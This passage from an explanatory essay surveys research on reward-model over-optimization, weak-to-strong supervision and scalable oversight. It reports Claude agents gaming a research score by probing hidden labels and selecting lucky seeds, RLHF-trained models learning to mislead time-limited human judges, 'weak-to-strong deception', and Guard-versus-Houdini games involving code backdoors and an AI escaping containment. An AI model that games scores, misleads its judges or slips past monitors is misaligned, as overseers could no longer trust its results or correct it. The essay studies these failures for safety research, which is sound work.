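The experiments fit this slow growth. The researchers trained proxies of three sizes on between 600 and 300,000 comparisons and recorded the highest gold score that best-of-n reached with each. For the smallest proxy, a curve in $\sqrt{\ln M}$ explained 99.2% of the variation, while a straight line in M explained 57%. Adding noise that changed about a third of the labels made the fit only slightly worse.

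This is much less hopeful than the retraining formula. In the invented example, three rounds would be enough to move the peak beyond 100 nats. At 90,000 comparisons per round, the number OpenAI used to train its proxies, that would take 270,000 comparisons. Under the limit set by Aouad and colleagues, with p equal to 1, supporting 100 nats would take about $10^{43}$ comparisons.

The two calculations give different answers because they make different assumptions about generalization. In the retraining formula, labels on a small sample of a policy's outputs are enough to guide the next round of training, however far training has already moved the policy. Under the independence assumption, those labels give no information about any other output. Collecting them in rounds wouldn't help, because past labels wouldn't show which new responses were worth comparing, and the same proof would still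 apply.

Real responses resemble one another. At the opposite extreme, suppose true value is a weighted sum of a thousand normally distributed features, and the weights never change. Optimizing against a reward model whose weights have a 0.99 correlation with the right ones then achieves 99% of the greatest possible gain at every divergence. Once developers had enough comparisons to estimate the thousand weights, they could optimize as hard as they liked. But this requires the weights to stay the same in regions where nobody has compared responses, which contradicts value fragility.

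The measured growth suggests that real reward models are some way from the happy case. The researchers tested them on new prompts, so they had to generalize, and the returns to data were still slow. But the test went only to about 8 nats, where even a perfect proxy could gain no more than four standard deviations if true value is normally distributed. That ceiling may explain some of the flattening.

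The assumption that true value is normally distributed matters too. If true value had an exponential tail, the best response in the data would improve with ln M instead of its square root, so doubling the usable nats would roughly double the gain. For the smallest proxy, ln M explained 99.0% of the variation, nearly as much as the square root, which explained 99.2%. With the two larger proxies and noise-free labels, the square root predicted significantly better. Aouad and colleagues leave tests with human preferences and with labels collected during training to later work.

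### Stronger judges

Developers can also improve the evaluator by building it from a larger model. *Nemotron-Cascade* (2025) describes training the same 7-billion-parameter policy against reward models with 7 to 72 billion parameters. The policy tended to raise its reward by writing longer answers when trained against the smallest reward model. Its answer length was much more stable with the largest, which also led to the highest score on ArenaHard, a chat benchmark, even after a correction for style. Compared with the smallest, the largest also improved accuracy on competition mathematics by about 3% but made almost no difference on code.

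In *Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models*, Raychev, Lile and Rafailov (2026) varied the size of both the judge and the policy. They chose creative writing because no program can check whether a story is good. The judges had 0.6 to 14 billion parameters and the policies 0.6 to 8 billion. A gold judge with 32 billion parameters compared the policies' stories, and they converted its verdicts into Elo ratings, the system used in chess. Among judges that gave a verdict without reasoning first, larger ones trained a better 4-billion-parameter policy, and this held even among judges larger than the policy.

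A judge's accuracy on a fixed set of stories poorly predicted how well it trained a policy. Judges that reasoned before giving a verdict were more accurate at every size, but judges that answered immediately produced better policies in seven of eight matched comparisons. When policy and judge both had 4 billion parameters, the policy trained by the reasoning judge peaked at a rating of 803 and fell to 501 by step 460, while the policy trained by the immediate judge peaked at 961. Raychev and colleagues used a different training method for each kind of judge, so the reasoning itself may not have caused the difference.

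A rising score on a benchmark for judges therefore doesn't establish that evaluators are keeping up with optimizers. Developers need to know how much optimization each judge can withstand, and measuring that requires a better judge. The gold judge in this experiment was trained on votes for Reddit stories. It matched 79% of the votes on stories outside its training data, but nobody knows how reliable it is on stories written by a heavily optimized policy. A smaller follow-up with a different judge was inconclusive.

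Evaluators can also change during training. In *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Preference Reward Models with Evolving Penalties* (2026), a separate language model checks the policy's outputs for signs of reward hacking and writes a penalty for each pattern it finds. A judge applies these penalties to later outputs, and the system drops any penalty that the policy no longer triggers. Such a system could respond to a new exploit very quickly if the language model recognizes it as an exploit.

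If the evaluator doesn't improve as fast as the optimizer, frequent updates may only teach the policy to hack in ways that the evaluator misses. The survey *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026) warns that policy and evaluator can settle into a state where these hacks continue undetected. It adds that models which generate their own rewards often fail to become reliable evaluators without human preference data.

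None of these experiments enlarges both models each round while collecting fresh labels, which is necessary to plot the ratio from the start of this section. Such an experiment is feasible now with a fixed gold judge, at least for models well below the judge's ability.

### Asking before acting

*Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* argues that an objective the designer fixes in advance needs a prohibitive amount of information to be safe. Marklund and colleagues suggest that an agent could instead keep learning what people want after deployment. It could take corrections from a designer watching it work, ask about outcomes it was unsure of, and infer people's preferences from its surroundings. They leave open when this would prevent a catastrophe.

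A simplified version of their model shows how asking might reduce the number of outcomes that need to be judged. Suppose one outcome in a hundred is safe and, independently, one in a million is attainable. An objective fixed beforehand has to be right about a huge number of outcomes. An agent that has already worked out which outcomes it can reach only needs to describe them one at a time and ask whether each is safe. On average, it would find a safe one after a hundred questions, however rare attainable outcomes are.

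This assumes that the designer always answers correctly. If they approve every safe outcome but also mistakenly approve 1% of the unsafe ones, about half of the approved outcomes will be unsafe, because unsafe outcomes are 99 times as common. If they mistakenly approve 10%, the share rises to 91%. This calculation involves no deception, and the result could be considerably worse if an agent searched for the outcomes most likely to win approval.

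Correcting the agent afterwards helps when the harm is visible and people can undo it. If a coding agent loosens a safety threshold on the power grid, an operator who notices can restore it, but one who doesn't understand the change may not discover its effect until it causes a blackout.

A strong model could answer the questions in the designer's place and might make far fewer mistakes. To keep unsafe outcomes to 1% of those approved, it could wrongly approve only about one unsafe outcome in 10,000. To check that it was this reliable, someone would have to be able to recognize the unsafe outcomes it had approved.

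## Weak models standing in for human judges

Nobody can check a superhuman model's verdicts if the right answers are unknown. Researchers can stage a similar problem with two present-day models and a task whose answers they know but withhold. Burns, Izmailov and colleagues (2023) did this at OpenAI in *Weak-to-Strong Generalization*. A small model stands in for the human and labels the data, making some mistakes, and a much larger model learns from those labels. The researchers then use the withheld answers to check whether the large model only matches its teacher or does better.

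The result bears on value fragility because slightly wrong labels could produce slightly wrong values. If strong models reliably learned what their judges meant despite mistakes in the labels, imperfect judges would matter much less.

The researchers first train the small model, or weak supervisor, on correct labels. It then labels new data, and the large model, or strong student, trains on these weak labels. Finally, they train another copy of the large model on correct labels to see how well it would have done with a perfect teacher. Burns and colleagues call this the strong ceiling. Their measure of success is the *performance gap recovered* (PGR):

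$$\text{PGR}=\frac{\text{weak-to-strong}-\text{weak}}{\text{strong ceiling}-\text{weak}}.$$

A student that only matches its supervisor has a PGR of 0%, and one that reaches the ceiling has a PGR of 100%. In one of the smaller experiments, AlexNet, an early image classifier, identified 56.6% of test photographs correctly. A newer vision model reached 74.9% when trained on correct labels and 64.2% when trained on AlexNet's labels. It therefore gained 7.6 of a possible 18.3 points over AlexNet, a PGR of 41.5%.

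A second student reached only 60.7%, but its ceiling was 63.7%, so its PGR was about 58%, higher than the more accurate student's. PGR measures how much of a student's own ability the weak labels bring out, so a high PGR doesn't guarantee a good model.

### Language, chess and preferences

The main experiments used base models from the GPT-4 family, whose pretraining compute varied by seven orders of magnitude. They covered 22 language datasets (on ethics, common sense, sentiment and other subjects), chess puzzles, and the human comparisons that OpenAI used to train ChatGPT's reward models.

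| Task | PGR with plain training on weak labels | Most successful addition | Effect on PGR |
|---|---|---|---|
| Language | Above 20% even with very weak supervisors, often above 50% for the largest students | Confidence loss | From about 25% to nearly 80% for the smallest supervisor and largest student |
| Chess | Near 0 with the smallest supervisors, above 40% across some small gaps | Training through models of intermediate size | Clearly higher, especially for larger students |
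| Reward modelling | Usually about 10%, almost never above 20% | Unsupervised training on the responses | Higher by 10 to 20 points |

The *confidence loss* is an extra term in the quantity that training minimizes. Plain training penalizes the student for every departure from the weak labels. The extra term rewards it for being confident in its own answer, even when that answer contradicts the label. If f(x) is the student's prediction, $f_w(x)$ the weak label and $\hat f(x)$ the student's own prediction turned into a definite yes or no, the loss is

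$$L=(1-\alpha)\,\mathrm{CE}(f(x),f_w(x))+\alpha\,\mathrm{CE}(f(x),\hat f(x)).$$

CE is cross-entropy, a standard measure of how badly one set of probabilities matches another. For the largest students, α rises from 0 to 0.75 over the first fifth of training, so the student first learns the task from the teacher, then relies more on its own answers. If the student favours an answer to which the teacher gives a probability of 30%, then once α reaches 0.75, training pulls the student's probability for that answer toward 82.5%.

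This method worked very well when the gap between teacher and student was large, but it made smaller students slightly worse. Burns and colleagues report results for it only on the language tasks. It forces half of the student's definite answers to be yes and half to be no, which they consider practical only for questions with few possible answers.

In chess, larger students recovered less of the gap. Some students with very weak supervisors did worse on the puzzles than the same models with no puzzle training. Bootstrapping, in which each model trains one slightly larger than itself, helped in chess but did little for the language tasks and nothing for reward modelling.

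Reward modelling had the weakest results, and it matters most for value fragility because developers optimize against the reward model. Burns and colleagues raised its PGR to between 30% and 40% by combining the unsupervised training with stopping when the student scored best against the hidden answers. They call this way of stopping cheating, since a developer without the hidden answers wouldn't know when to stop.

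### How a student can outdo its teacher

The usual explanation is that the student learned the relevant concepts before it was trained on the labels. Training on a large part of the internet gives a model a good representation of what makes a review favourable or an excuse reasonable. The labels only have to indicate which of its many concepts the task is about, and labels with mistakes in them can do that.

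Whether a teacher's mistakes are random or systematic also matters. Suppose two teachers are each right 75% of the time, and a student gives 25 similar examples whichever label the teacher gave most of them. If the first teacher's errors are random, the majority label is right more than 99% of the time. If the second teacher is always wrong about one type of question, the majority label for that type is wrong, and the student learns the error as if it were part of the task.

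Burns and colleagues tested this with science questions. In one version, the supervisors could use only some of the features available to the student, so the student could reproduce their mistakes exactly, and it improved on them very little. In another, the researchers flipped correct labels at random until they were only as accurate as the supervisors' labels, and the student did far better than the labels it was trained on.

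Real weak models fall somewhere in between. Larger students agreed with the supervisor's errors less often than smaller ones did, even though they had more than enough capacity to learn them. But with plain training, students' rate of agreement with the supervisor was often higher than the supervisor's accuracy. If a supervisor is right 70% of the time and a student agrees with it 80% of the time, at least 10% of all answers must be errors they share.

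More training can make this worse. When the gap between supervisor and student was large, the student's true accuracy often rose and then fell during the first pass through the training data. For the language tasks, stopping at the best point instead of the end would have added 15 points to PGR. The pattern resembles over-optimization, with the weak labels as the proxy. With plain training on unlimited data, the student should imitate its supervisor perfectly, so its PGR would be zero.

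### Errors that more labels don't remove

In *Limitations of refinement methods for weak to strong generalization*, Somerstep, Ritov and colleagues (2025) prove that, under their assumptions, two common methods for learning from weak labels fail to produce the right answers, however many labels they use. They treat a language model as having several ways of answering, which they call latent concepts. The strong model can already answer in each way, and aligning it changes only how often it uses each one. The weak labels carry information about the right mixture, but they are also biased.

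A model trained plainly on the labels learns some of those biases, however much data there is. In the second method, *label refinement*, the strong model is given some weakly labelled examples and writes new labels for its own training. The examples help it infer which concept people want, but generally leave it uncertain. Suppose the right concept is always A, and the examples lead the model to use A 90% of the time and B 10%. If it refines a million labels, about 100,000 will come from B, and refining another million won't lower that share.

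Somerstep and colleagues also describe an idealized procedure that does converge on the right answers. The data therefore contain enough information, but the procedure may not be practical for tasks such as mathematical reasoning. Other theorists have proved, under different assumptions about how models represent a task, that plain training on a weak model's labels can succeed. The pessimistic theorem is a reason to doubt that data alone will solve the problem, but it doesn't establish how large the remaining error would be in a real model.

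Weak teachers fail more visibly when they judge unfamiliar cases. For example, a radiologist used to scans from one machine may misread scans from another. Jeon, Sobotka and colleagues (2025) imitated this in *Weak-to-Strong Generalization under Distribution Shifts* by training a weak image classifier on ordinary photographs and having it label corrupted ones. For 11 of 19 types of corruption, the student trained on those labels was less accurate than its teacher, so PGR was negative. Extremal Goodhart involves a similar shift away from familiar cases.

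Jeon and colleagues had more success with several weak teachers at once. Their method starts with the examples on which all the teachers agree, then adjusts how much weight the student gives each teacher. The student usually ended up giving the most weight to the best teacher, although nothing in its training data identified that teacher. The method beat the best alternative by 33% to 57%, depending on the type of task. But the method depends on the teachers making different mistakes, because when they all get a question wrong in the same way, their agreement makes the error look reliable.

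Developers could also keep only the labels they trust. Burns and colleagues tried training only on the examples where the weak supervisor was most confident. This helped when about 60% of the labels were right, but stopped helping once 70% to 80% were. They also tried training only on easy problems with correct labels, which people could provide if they labelled only what they could check. Large models trained this way often did well on language tasks. In chess, training on easy puzzles improved results on somewhat harder ones, but not on the hardest.

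### Nine Claude agents and a score to raise

By 2026, AI agents could take over much of the search for better methods. In *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, Wen, Qiu and colleagues gave nine copies of Claude Opus 4.6 a weak model with 0.5 billion parameters, a strong one with 4 billion, and a set of comparisons between chat responses. The agents devised methods, ran experiments and shared their findings on a forum, while a remote server returned the PGR of the predictions they submitted. Two of the researchers had already spent seven days tuning four earlier methods and reached a PGR of 0.23. The agents reached 0.97 in 800 hours of combined work, which cost about $18,000.

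The task, predicting preferences between chat responses, was similar to the one on which OpenAI had recovered the least, but the models were far smaller. One of the agents' methods, with a PGR of 0.78, first has the untrained strong model compare each pair of responses in several ways. The method uses these comparisons to estimate how likely each weak label is to be wrong, then combines the label with the strong model's prediction to produce a corrected label. The student trains on the corrected labels, and the process repeats with the student's improved predictions. Like the confidence loss, this works only if the strong model's initial predictions are useful.

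Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026), a shorter account of the same study, reports that on new tasks the best method achieved a PGR of 0.94 at judging answers to math problems and 0.47 at judging code, twice the human baseline. A second method achieved 0.75 on math but made results worse on code. Wen and colleagues explain that this method relied heavily on the strong model's untrained predictions, which were much poorer for code.

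The researchers also tried one method on Claude Sonnet 4 with Anthropic's production training system. It improved the results by half a point, which could have been chance. The untrained model's preferences between responses were too weak to correct many labels, though the researchers suspect that a better way of eliciting them would have helped. Anthropic calls this method the agents' most effective one, but Wen and colleagues identify it as the method with a PGR of 0.78. If Wen and colleagues are right, the best method hasn't been tested in production.

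The search itself optimized a proxy. The agents could submit as many predictions as they liked, so they could use the test data to choose between methods. One tactic was to train the same method with many random seeds and keep the best result. If luck alone gave the scores a standard deviation of 0.04, the best of 100 seeds would score about 0.10 above their average, and none of that advantage would carry over to new data. Agents also worked out hidden labels by changing single predictions and watching the score. On the coding task, they ran the programs instead of learning to judge them.

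The researchers had not predicted these hacks, and new ones appeared after they patched the environment. They disqualified the cases they detected. The 0.94 on mathematics is better evidence than the 0.97, because the agents developed the method on other data and the researchers allowed only its settings to change.

A follow-up, *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (2026), asked newer Claude agents to train models out of ten known faults, including deception and sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear). The best methods also worked on models up to 4.7 times larger. But the study didn't involve weak supervision, and the agents had a measure of each fault to guide their work.

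### Where the analogy with people breaks down

Burns and colleagues acknowledge that their experiment differs from the problem it represents, and their main worry is imitation. A language model learns to predict human text, so a superhuman one would probably be extremely good at predicting what a person would say about an answer, including the person's mistakes. Nobody trains GPT-4 to predict the mistakes of a much smaller model, so a student model may be less prone to copying its teacher's mistakes in these experiments than it would be with a human teacher.

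To test an extreme version of this, the researchers added the weak supervisor's verdict to every question, so the student could copy it directly. With plain training, average PGR fell from around 20% to 0.2%. With the confidence loss, it fell from around 80% to about 5%, although the student still clearly beat its supervisor on several tasks. A real student would have to predict the human's verdict instead of reading it, but a sufficiently good predictor would be in nearly the same position. In Burns and colleagues' main experiments, however, larger students copied fewer errors. They suggest checking with real people, for example by having eight- or nine-year-olds supervise a strong model.

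Another difference is that GPT-4's pretraining data included human answers to questions much like the test questions. Superhuman knowledge may be harder to bring out if no text has ever expressed it. Burns and colleagues respond by citing the AlexNet experiment, where the student models had learned from unlabeled images and had never done a classification task, but still recovered 42% to 58% of the gap.

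This reply is fair, but people had devised the categories for objects they could see, and a vision model might well group such objects together by itself. It is much less clear that a model would group together the plans that are good for people in the long run. Burns and colleagues list this among the assumptions behind their approach. They assume that a superhuman model will have some suitable concept, such as honesty, that extends to new cases as people would want if they understood everything the model does, and that the concept will be natural enough to the model for weak labels to bring it out. Defenders of value fragility doubt these assumptions.

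The experiments also have a known ceiling. Measuring PGR requires correct labels, and Burns and colleagues used them many times while developing their methods, though they kept GPT-4 and about half the language datasets for the final tests. On a task that no person can do, there are no correct labels to use. Suppose a judge is right about 80% of yes-or-no questions and a student disagrees with the judge on 20% of them. Someone who sees only the disagreement can't tell whether the student corrected all of the judge's mistakes, which would make it right 100% of the time, or kept them all and added as many of its own, which would make it right 60% of the time.

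Burns and colleagues hope to find signs of success that can be checked without correct labels, such as whether the student gives consistent answers to related questions. Some of the Claude agents checked whether the student still preferred the same response when the order of the two responses was reversed. Such tests catch inconsistent answers, but a student that is consistently wrong passes them.

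For reward modelling, the "correct" labels are people's preferences, so even a PGR of 100% would leave those people's consistent mistakes in place. "Weak-to-Strong Generalization" doesn't claim that the method would recover ideal human values. The aim is to align a moderately superhuman model well enough that it can safely take over alignment research, and the paper assumes that this doesn't require settling hard questions about human values.

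### Accuracy and optimization

Nearly all these studies measure accuracy on a fixed set of ordinary test questions, not on outputs that an optimizer has searched for. Burns and colleagues trained reward models but didn't train a policy against them, so they leave open how well the models would withstand optimization. Their wider plan assumes either that alignment needs only a little optimization against what the student has learned, or that what the student has learned can be made robust enough for more.

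An invented example shows how much PGR can miss. A weak supervisor picks the better of two responses 75% of the time, and the ceiling is 95%. The student matches the ceiling except that it has learned from the supervisor to rate one kind of confident nonsense above everything else. One response in a thousand is nonsense of this kind, so it appears in about 0.2% of the test pairs. The student's accuracy is therefore about 94.8%, and its PGR is 99%. Yet best-of-64 sampling using the student's ratings selects nonsense 6% of the time, and best-of-1,000 selects it 63% of the time.

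A student with a PGR of 50% could do better. If its extra errors were light-tailed noise unrelated to quality, harder selection would keep improving the responses. The method with the higher PGR can therefore be the worse one under strong optimization. *Rethinking Reward Model Evaluation* (2024) argues that a measure of a reward model's error can predict how a policy will do only if it reveals possible over-optimization. In its experiments, best-of-n sampling hardly lowered gold scores with one gold model, but with another it noticeably lowered them for nearly all proxies.

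Few if any published experiments train a strong reward model on weak labels and then optimize against it with increasing pressure. Studies of over-optimization usually do the reverse, training a small student on labels from a large teacher. *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization* (2023) explains that researchers generally choose a gold model much larger than the proxy because real human preferences are too complex for the proxy to capture. Studies of weak supervision do train a large student, but most don't then optimize against it.

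Jeon and colleagues come closer by testing what a policy does after learning from a weak judge. They used DPO to train a 7-billion-parameter model directly on the preferences of a 0.5-billion-parameter one, and GPT-4o judged the resulting text. But they chose how long to train by validation error, so training was designed to stop near the best point. Gao and colleagues' curves in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* are informative because they continue past that point.

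### Failures where the teacher doesn't know

In *Super(ficial)-alignment*, Yang, Shen and colleagues (2024) had a weak model teach a strong one to prefer harmless responses while a second training signal worked against that goal. In one version, the second signal directly rewarded harmful predictions. In another, it consisted of examples of helpfulness, which can conflict with harmlessness. The researchers then looked for cases that the strong model got right without the conflicting signal but wrong with it.

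In almost every experiment, some of these new errors appeared where the strong model knew the right answer and the weak one didn't, so the weak teacher couldn't notice them. Yang and colleagues call this weak-to-strong deception and measure it by the share of new errors that are of this kind. The share grew as the gap between the models widened. Having an intermediate model learn from the weak model and then teach the strong one reduced the problem somewhat.

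The word "deception" implies more intent than is needed to explain these results. An unsure teacher gives labels close to 50%, which influence the student only weakly, so a competing signal can outweigh them more easily. In the version with a direct reward for harm, under the paper's settings, the loss on a single example can have a minimum at a harmful prediction only if the teacher's confidence in the harmless answer is below 75%. The main results use the same 75% threshold to decide whether the teacher knows an answer. Errors would therefore collect where the teacher is ignorant, even if the student hid nothing. This threshold can't explain everything, because Yang and colleagues report the same pattern at other thresholds, and the version with helpfulness data contains no direct reward for harm.

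The share can also rise simply because there are more cases that only the strong model knows. If the strong model knows 60% of the answers, the weak one knows 30%, and the two are unrelated, then only the strong model knows the answer in 42% of cases. If the strong model knows 80%, the figure is 56%, so errors scattered at random would produce a higher deception score. Still, the errors harm a judge equally whether or not they are strategic. Optimization is also a competing pressure, and it meets less resistance where the judge is unsure.

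### The missing experiment

Researchers could combine weak supervision with hard optimization using existing techniques. A large gold model would stand for true value. A small model would learn from the gold model's verdicts and then label comparisons to train a large reward model, the student. Another copy of the large reward model, the ceiling, would learn directly from the gold verdicts. The researchers would then optimize the same policy separately against the small model, the student and the ceiling, record the gold score at each step, and calculate PGR from those scores instead of from accuracy.

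In these invented results, all three gold scores follow the best-of-n formula d(a − bd). The student's gold score initially rises almost as fast as the ceiling's, but the student's flaws reduce it twice as fast.

| Nats | Weak supervisor | Student | Ceiling | PGR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.45 | 0.75 | 0.90 | 67% |
| 9 | 0.45 | 1.05 | 2.10 | 36% |
| 25 | −0.75 | −0.25 | 2.50 | 15% |
| 49 | −3.15 | −3.15 | 2.10 | 0% |

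At one nat, weak supervision looks like a success. By 49 nats, the policy trained against the student is as bad as the one trained against its teacher, while the one trained against the ceiling is still far better than it was at the start. The decline in PGR would already be obvious at nine nats, which best-of-n sampling can reach with about 22,000 samples per prompt. If PGR instead stayed at 67% or rose as the pressure increased, it would be evidence that strong models can correct their judges' mistakes even in the outputs that optimization favors.

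## Experiments in which the model already outperforms its judge

Experiments on weak supervision use a small model in place of a person who can't check the answers. Some domains don't need a stand-in, because present systems already produce work that their real judges can't evaluate reliably. To learn anything from such a case, experimenters must be able to check the work in a way the judge can't.

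A little algebra shows why. Suppose a model is right with probability c, and the judge accepts right outputs with probability t and wrong ones with probability f. The judge's approval rate is then

$$A = c\,t+(1-c)\,f.$$

Suppose the model is right half the time, and the judge accepts 80% of right answers and 40% of wrong ones, which gives an approval rate of 60%. After more training, the rate rises to 70%. The model may now be right 75% of the time, or it may still be right half the time while the judge accepts 60% of its wrong answers instead of 40%. Someone who sees only the judge's verdicts can't tell which happened.

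The second route can be a withheld answer, more time, a set of hidden tests or an exact rule. It should not share the judge's blind spots, or it will confirm the judge's mistakes. (A gold reward model serves as a second route only because the experimenters declare its scores to be the truth.)

### Three minutes to check an answer

Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) used people as judges in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (reinforcement learning from human feedback).

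In one task, a model answered questions about passages of roughly 5,000 tokens, choosing between two answers and arguing for its choice. Thirty-five people, most of them teachers, writers, editors or students, then had three minutes to decide which answer was right, with the passage in front of them. In the other task, a model wrote programs, and ten students with Python experience had ten minutes to decide whether each one worked. They could run the program and write their own tests. Both groups earned more for correct verdicts.

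The second route relied mostly on giving people more time. With no time limit, three to five readers had already determined the answer to each question, and people had written an average of 34 tests for each programming problem. A program counted as correct only if it passed all the tests for its problem.

The researchers used PPO to optimize two 7-billion-parameter models. For the questions, they tried two reward models, one trained on people's judgments of similar arguments and the other on general chat preferences. For the programs, evaluators in a pilot study had usually written only two or three simple tests, so the researchers rewarded the model for passing the two easiest tests. This reward correlated with the evaluators' verdicts at 0.59, nearly as high as the 0.63 correlation between evaluators.

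Training barely changed how often the models were right, but it changed the evaluators' verdicts a great deal:

| Task and reward | Approval | Evaluators' error rate | Wrong outputs accepted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Questions, judgments of similar arguments | Up 6.0 points | 42.9% to 58.5% | 41.0% to 65.1% |
| Questions, general chat preferences | Up 9.4 points | 40.8% to 48.2% | 46.7% to 70.2% |
| Programs, two easiest tests | Up 14.3 points | 31.3% to 45.7% | 29.6% to 47.9% |

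The last column covers only problems the model got wrong both before and after training. In the first row, the evaluators ended up wrong more than half the time. If developers had used those verdicts as labels for another round of training, most of the labels would have been wrong.

Lack of effort doesn't explain the decline. The evaluators used the full three minutes on both versions of the question-answering model, and they spent slightly longer on the trained model's programs and wrote slightly more tests. Before training, the model's arguments for wrong answers often contradicted themselves or cited irrelevant evidence. After training, the arguments were more consistent and their invented evidence was more convincing. The wrong programs became harder to read and could pass every test the evaluators wrote. In one case, evaluators easily found the error in the original model's program,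 which passed 58% of the hidden tests, but accepted the trained model's program, which passed 27%.

As a check, the researchers also trained models directly on the correct answers. These models became more accurate, and their remaining errors misled people far less often. This suggests that the flaws in the reward caused the problem, rather than reinforcement learning as such.

Wen and colleagues also tried to detect flawed programs from the model's internal activity. Earlier researchers had built a detector that did this almost perfectly, but they had tested it on a model deliberately trained to write flawed programs. A similar detector did little better than guessing on the models in this experiment.

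### What the model could have known

Chandna, Fluri and Carroll have since reported what they consider major bugs in the study's training code (*Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*). They became suspicious while trying to build on the study, when their trained models gave the same letter, either A or B, about 98% of the time.

They found that the training code cut every passage off at fewer than 500 tokens, about a tenth of the average passage's length. When they asked GPT-4o whether the shortened passages contained enough information to settle the questions, it answered no for 86% to 88% of them. The reward models received only the question, the two answers and the argument, without the passage, so they could reward an argument for sounding right but couldn't check it against the text.

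Chandna and colleagues then repeated the experiment with the general reward model. They switched to a newer language model, had it reason before answering, and gave both models the full passage. Accuracy rose from 49% to 72% as the reward rose. When they removed the full passage but kept the other changes, accuracy stayed close to chance but didn't fall, so they concluded that reward hacking had disappeared even without the full passage. That conclusion depends on defining reward hacking as a rising reward with falling accuracy. People can accept more wrong answers even if accuracy stays level, and Chandna and colleagues did not repeat the study with human evaluators.

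They are more cautious about the programs. The code cut off about a third of the problem descriptions and limited solutions to 384 tokens, which may have encouraged dense, unreadable programs. Still, they would be somewhat surprised if this accounted for most of the effect.

*Do Language Models Really Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, a version of Fluri, Chandna and Carroll's critique on the forum LessWrong, includes a reply from the original authors. They say that truncation is common in popular training software, and that they withheld the passage from the reward model on purpose because people with little time can't check a long text either. They stand by their claim that the deception was unintended.

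The reply is a reasonable description of hurried human judges, but the main difficulty remains that the model argued better than its evaluators while knowing less about the subject. On most questions, it had seen too little of the passage to know the answer, while its evaluators had the whole passage for three minutes. The question-answering result therefore shows that a model can learn to persuade people without knowing the truth, but it is poor evidence about a system that knows more than its judges. The rerun is mildly encouraging on that point, since a model that could find the right answers learned to give them.

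Even in the rerun, the model was wrong 28% of the time, and nobody has measured how convincing those wrong answers were. Someone could test this by giving evaluators three minutes to judge each answer. If they accepted 70% of the wrong answers and 80% of the right ones, their approval would be a poor guide to which answers were right, even though the model was much more accurate than before.

### Guards and Houdinis

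Wen and colleagues compared two versions of a model with one group of judges per task. Forecasting needs a series of judges and a series of systems, with some common scale for both. Engels, Baek and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight*, built one from Elo ratings. They had language models play games in which a "Houdini" tries to get past a "Guard", and gave each model a separate rating in each role. If the ratings are $E_G$ and $E_H$, the Guard wins with probability

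$$p=\frac{1}{1+10^{(E_H-E_G)/400}}.$$

With equal ratings the Guard wins half the time, and a Guard 400 points behind wins one game in eleven.

They measured general ability by each model's rating on Chatbot Arena, a site where people vote for the better of two chatbots' replies, and plotted the rating in each role against general ability. They expected each plot to be flat while models are too weak to play at all, then rise, then flatten once more ability no longer helps. The slopes of the two rising lines indicate whether judges or their opponents gain more from an increase in general ability.

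Each of the four games gave a different result. In Mafia, a party game in which five villagers try to identify one hidden killer, players in both roles did better as they became more capable, and the villagers (the Guards) improved faster. In Debate, two models argued for opposite answers to a question, and a judge without access to the source material chose between them. More capable judges did better, but more capable debaters gained nothing overall because their opponents were also more capable.

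In Backdoor Code, Houdini hid a malicious function in a program and the Guard had to spot it. The Guard's line was nearly flat, while Houdini's was steep because stronger models were more likely to produce a backdoor that worked at all. Guards caught the working backdoors of stronger models as often as those of weaker ones. A single slope can therefore combine skill at the task with skill at fooling the judge.

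Engels and colleagues used the fitted lines to estimate how often oversight would succeed if the target system were 400 points above the first Guard in general ability:

| Game | Estimated success | What decides the result |
|---|---|---|
| Debate | 51.7% | Known answers to the questions |
| Mafia | 13.5% | The roles assigned at the start |
| Backdoor Code | 10.0% | Tests of the altered program, and whether the Guard flags it |
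| Wargames | 9.4% | The verdict of another language model |

The success rate of about 52% quoted in summaries is for Debate alone. A judge who picked a side at random would be right 50% of the time, so at 52% the judge contributes almost nothing. In the other games, according to the paper, a Guard playing at random would almost never win.

All four estimates also allow for a chain of overseers. A trusted model oversees a slightly stronger one, which then becomes the trusted model for the next step, and every step has to succeed. Suppose both roles gain one rating point for each point of general ability, and a Guard has a 400-point advantage over a Houdini of equal ability. If the target is 400 points above the Guard, the gap cancels the Guard's advantage, so it wins 50% of the time. If the Guard instead oversees a model 200 points above it, which then oversees the target, each step succeeds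 76% of the time and both succeed 58% of the time. With three equal steps, the chance that all succeed is 56%. If Guards have no advantage at equal ability, one step succeeds 9% of the time and two steps only 6%. The estimates in the table use the best number of steps for each game, so a single overseer would do no better.

These numbers are far from measuring superhuman systems. The 14 models' Chatbot Arena ratings spanned 274 points, from 1103 to 1377, so a gap of 400 is an extrapolation. The strongest model was a version of GPT-4o from early 2025. The Debate results come from only 20 questions per dataset, and on one of the four datasets the ratings of both judges and debaters were mostly flat.

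Wargames also lacks a real second route. Houdini played an AI trying to escape from a fictional company, and a third model, Gemini 2.0 Flash, narrated the events and decided whether it had escaped. Gemini's narration had recurring quirks. In 12% of the transcripts, the AI tried to manipulate a scientist named Dr. Anya Sharma, apparently a character from a chatbot site. The results may depend more on how Gemini tells stories than on how well a monitor can contain an AI.

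The experiment also involves almost no optimization. The researchers told the Houdinis to deceive but did not train them against the Guards, because they could not retrain many of the models. Wen and colleagues did train a model against an imitation of their evaluators' verdicts, and the evaluators got much worse at judging it even though the model was no larger. The same could happen to the Guards, in which case success rates measured with prompted models would be too optimistic.

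### A superhuman evaluator with a blind spot

Go lets researchers test whether the trouble ends once the judge is good enough, because Go programs contain learned evaluators that are far better than any human. KataGo, a freely available program, has a neural network that suggests moves and estimates the chance of winning from any position. A search procedure uses the network to explore possible continuations. Researchers measure the amount of search in visits, roughly the number of positions the program examines before each move. With a few thousand visits, KataGo is much stronger than the best human players.

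In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022) trained an adversary program solely to beat the Go program KataGo. KataGo's network is the judge, the adversary is the optimizer, and the rules of Go provide a second way to evaluate the outcome. The adversary could query the network on any position but couldn't see its weights, and in a game it could only place stones or pass, like any other player.

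Their first adversary tricked KataGo into passing too early, which ended the game while the adversary was ahead under KataGo's computer scoring rules. This worked almost every time when KataGo played without search. The researchers then blocked the trick with a simple rule about passing and trained a second adversary, using about 14% of the computing power used to train KataGo.

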